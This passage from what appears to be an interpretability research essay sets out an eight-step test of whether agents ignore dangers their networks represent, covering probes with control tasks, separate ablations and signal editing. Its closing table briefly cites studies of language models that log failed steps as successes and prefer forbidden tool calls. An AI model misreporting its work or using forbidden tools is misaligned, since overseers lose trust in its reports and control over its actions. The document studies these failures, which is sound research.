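A program that searches, such as AlphaZero, uses its value head while choosing a move, so a danger that lowers the value estimates is both available and used. AlphaZero compares moves using the estimates for the positions that follow them. It does not use the estimate for the current position in that comparison, so a low estimate there cannot directly change the choice.

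For an agent that does not search, the critic's estimate is probably best treated only as evidence about the agent. The trunk's activation, rather than this estimate, may be what registers the saw. The agent has the information if its actor can respond to that activation, however the critic is classified. The actor cannot respond if the activation exists only in a separate critic network.

### A test in eight steps

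The steps below turn the five premises from the first section into an experiment. Those that require less work come first, because an early failure can make the rest unnecessary.

| Step | What the researcher does | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares states that are identical except for the hazard | The critic responded to scenery or to something else that accompanies the hazard |
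| 2 | Shows that an available action escapes the hazard | The danger was unavoidable, so the actor had no reason to change |
| 3 | Measures the responses of both outputs on a normalised scale | The gap comes from different units, or from a signal too weak to move the actor |
| 4 | Forces each action and reads the critic afterwards | The critic's estimate falls, but does not favour the safe action |
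| 5 | Probes the activations that feed the actor, using control tasks | The information was absent at the moment of choice, or the probe did the work itself |
| 6 | Removes the hazard direction from each output's input separately | The actor was using the signal after all, or the critic was using a different one |
| 7 | Passes the signal to the actor and checks whether it avoids the hazard | The signal was unusable, or the agent lacked the skill to escape |
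| 8 | Looks for a second hazard with the reverse pattern | A single weakness affects both outputs, and acting is simply the harder task |

In step 2, the escape also has to be worth more than running on. An agent can avoid a saw by turning back, but if it then never reaches the coin, turning back is worth 0. Running on, which is worth 0.20, would then be the better choice.

Normalising the responses in step 3 solves the problem of units, but it doesn't answer the resource objection that the signal may be too faint to change the actor's scores. The researcher can test this by increasing the saw's size or contrast in stages. If the actor starts to respond when the saw is twice its usual size, the original signal was probably too weak. If the critic's response keeps growing while the actor's scores stay flat, a weak signal is a much less likely explanation.

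A critic can rank the actions wrongly, as CoinRun's did at the end wall, so the researcher should check step 4 by playing each forced action through to the end of the level and comparing the results with the critic's ranking.

### Probes with control tasks

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its success may come from its own training rather than from what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word's part of speech with one of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might have tag 17 in every sentence. These tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag.

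Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help. Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It could likewise change whether an actor's trunk or a critic's trunk seems to represent a saw better.

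A probe for saws could score well by memorising which levels contain them, since networks can learn to recognise levels by their scenery. To test for this, a researcher could toss a coin for each training level, label all its frames "saw" or "no saw" accordingly, and train a second probe of the same kind on those labels. Suppose that the first probe is right about real saws in 96% of frames. If the second probe predicts the random labels 94% of the time, the first may be recognising levels. If the second gets only 60% of them right, the first is probably detecting something about saws. The researcher could also test the saw probe on new levels.

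*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a finer control. Its probes predict whether an activation from a language model's written reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, one of its controls shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between activations and labels. All 50 main probes did better than this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. In a platform game, saws may be more common late in a level, and shuffling the saw labels among frames from the same part of the level would control for that.

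Even a selective probe needs a comparison with the raw input. A network's activations can't contain more information about saws than the image they are computed from. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. A powerful enough probe could therefore decode nearly everything on the screen from an agent's activations.

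A simple probe measures how easy the information is to extract. Harding therefore suggests using only probes that plausibly stand in for how the rest of the network could read the information, such as linear probes and the smallest probes that work. Linear probes suit the CoinRun agents well because their policy head is a single linear layer. If a linear probe on that layer's input can detect a saw, the head could also respond to the saw, given suitable weights. The next two steps address whether it can respond with its actual weights.

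### Editing what each output receives

A fair ablation should remove the information about the saw and leave everything else unchanged. Harding requires the edit to make every successful, plausible probe less certain about the property, because nobody knows which probe best matches how the network decodes it. The same activations may carry information about platforms or enemies, so a researcher should compare the edit with one that removes a random direction.

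Step 6 applies the edit to the critic's input and the actor's input separately. If the outputs share a last layer, this means editing each head's weights. The results should distinguish three explanations:

| Edit | The actor ignores the signal | The actor uses the signal, but weakly | The critic relies on another cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard direction removed for the critic only | Value estimate stops falling | Value estimate stops falling | Value estimate still falls |
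| Hazard direction removed for the actor only | Action scores do not change | Score for jumping drops relative to running | Either result is possible |

Editing the actor can't raise the death rate much at a saw the agent already runs into, so the action scores are a more sensitive measure. It also helps to repeat the edit at saws the agent normally avoids. If the agent starts dying there, the actor uses the direction in general but failed to use it at the problem saw, which would be good evidence that information about the danger was available. If nothing changes, the actor may still detect saws through a duplicate signal.

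The simplest edit in step 7 is to multiply the part of the actor's input that lies along the hazard direction. For example, the agent might jump on 10% of its approaches to a saw before the edit, and on 80% after the researcher triples that part. On clear ground that part is close to zero, so the agent should behave as before. Adding a fixed amount of the hazard direction to every frame is a weaker test. If the agent then jumps 80% of the time at saws and 78% on clear ground, the edit has only made it jump more often in general.

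If multiplying the signal has no effect, the researcher can add a new connection from the hazard direction to the score for jumping. If the agent then clears the saw, the signal was accurate enough to guide it, and the agent had the skill to escape. But the researcher supplied the connection, so the danger was not available to the original actor. The probe that blocked language models from proceeding after a failed step was a similar addition. An explicit warning in a prompt, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged but gives the model a new and clearer signal.

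Even if this step succeeds, it does not explain why the agent ignored the hazard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that this kind of intervention can work through unintended pathways, and a direction found in one setting may not work in another. The researcher should therefore choose the direction and its strength on one set of levels and test them on a different set.

### A second hazard with the reverse pattern

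For the last step, a researcher needs a hazard that the actor avoids but the critic evaluates incorrectly. The critic's estimate must be wrong for the case where the agent does not escape. A value estimate that stays high is not enough to show this, because it can be accurate for an agent that reliably escapes.

Suppose that the agent runs into saws, but that the critic correctly outputs 0.20 after a forced run. At pits, the agent jumps 99% of the time. When the researcher forces it to run on, the critic still outputs 0.85 just before the fall, although the true value is close to 0. If the hazards differed only in how strongly the trunk represented them, both the actor and the critic should do better with the more strongly represented one. Here the critic does better with saws and the actor does better with pits, so strength of representation alone can't explain the results.

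Such a pair may be fairly easy to find, since the critic of an agent that always jumps over pits is never trained on what happens when the agent doesn't jump. Double dissociations in other networks have made clear that such a pair would not show that the network has separate systems for saws and pits. Of the eight steps, this one is probably the least important for an artificial agent, because the edits in steps 6 and 7 test the route from the signal to the action directly. It matters more for patients, in whom researchers can't make such edits.

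### How the cases compare

The table applies the test to the patients and agents from earlier sections. "Done" means a study carried out the step and the result fits the pattern of an ignored danger. "Partly" means the study used an incomplete version of the step or examined only one output. "Failed" means the result counts against the pattern, and a dash means nobody appears to have tried the step. If a case involves no hazard, the step applies to whatever fact the system seemed to ignore, such as a coin or a winning move. If there is no critic, the test uses a stated judgement about the options, where the study recorded one.

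No case passes every step. The chess network, the language models with misleading logs and the language models with forbidden tool calls have been tested on the most steps, but none of these studies removed the relevant signal from two outputs separately.

| Case | 1. Matched states | 2. Safe action | 3. Scaled responses | 4. Critic after each action | 5. Controlled probe | 6. Separate ablations | 7. Signal passed on | 8. Reverse case |
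|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the gambling task | Partly | Done | – | Partly | – | – | – | Failed |
| Patients who cannot recognise faces | Partly | Done | Failed | – | – | – | Partly | – |
| Enduro network with two streams | – | – | Partly | – | – | – | – | – |
| Procgen agents with changed backgrounds | Failed | – | Partly | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ms. Pac-Man agent and ghosts | Partly | – | Partly | – | – | – | – | – |
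| Amidar agent and moved enemies | Failed | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| CoinRun agent without its hazard detectors | Partly | Done | – | – | – | Partly | – | – |
| CoinRun agent and the moved coin | Failed | Done | – | Failed | Partly | – | – | – |
| Maze agent and cheese | Partly | Done | – | – | – | Partly | Partly | – |
| Chess network and forgotten puzzles | Partly | Done | – | Done | Partly | Partly | Partly | – |
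| KataGo and cyclic groups | Failed | Done | – | Failed | – | – | – | – |
| AlphaZero agents that misjudge won positions | – | Failed | – | Failed | – | – | – | Partly |
| Atari agents with robust training | – | – | – | Failed | – | – | – | – |
| Language models and impossible boards | – | Failed | – | – | Partly | – | – | – |
| Language models and tic-tac-toe threats | Partly | Partly | – | – | Failed | – | – | – |
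| Web agent choosing unavailable actions | – | Done | – | – | Partly | – | Partly | – |
| Language models and predictable opponents | – | Done | – | – | Failed | – | Failed | – |
| Language models and failed steps logged as successes | Done | Done | Partly | – | Partly | – | Partly | – |
| Language models that accept harmful requests | – | Done | – | – | Partly | – | Partly | Partly |
| Language models that prefer forbidden tool calls | – | Done | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | – |
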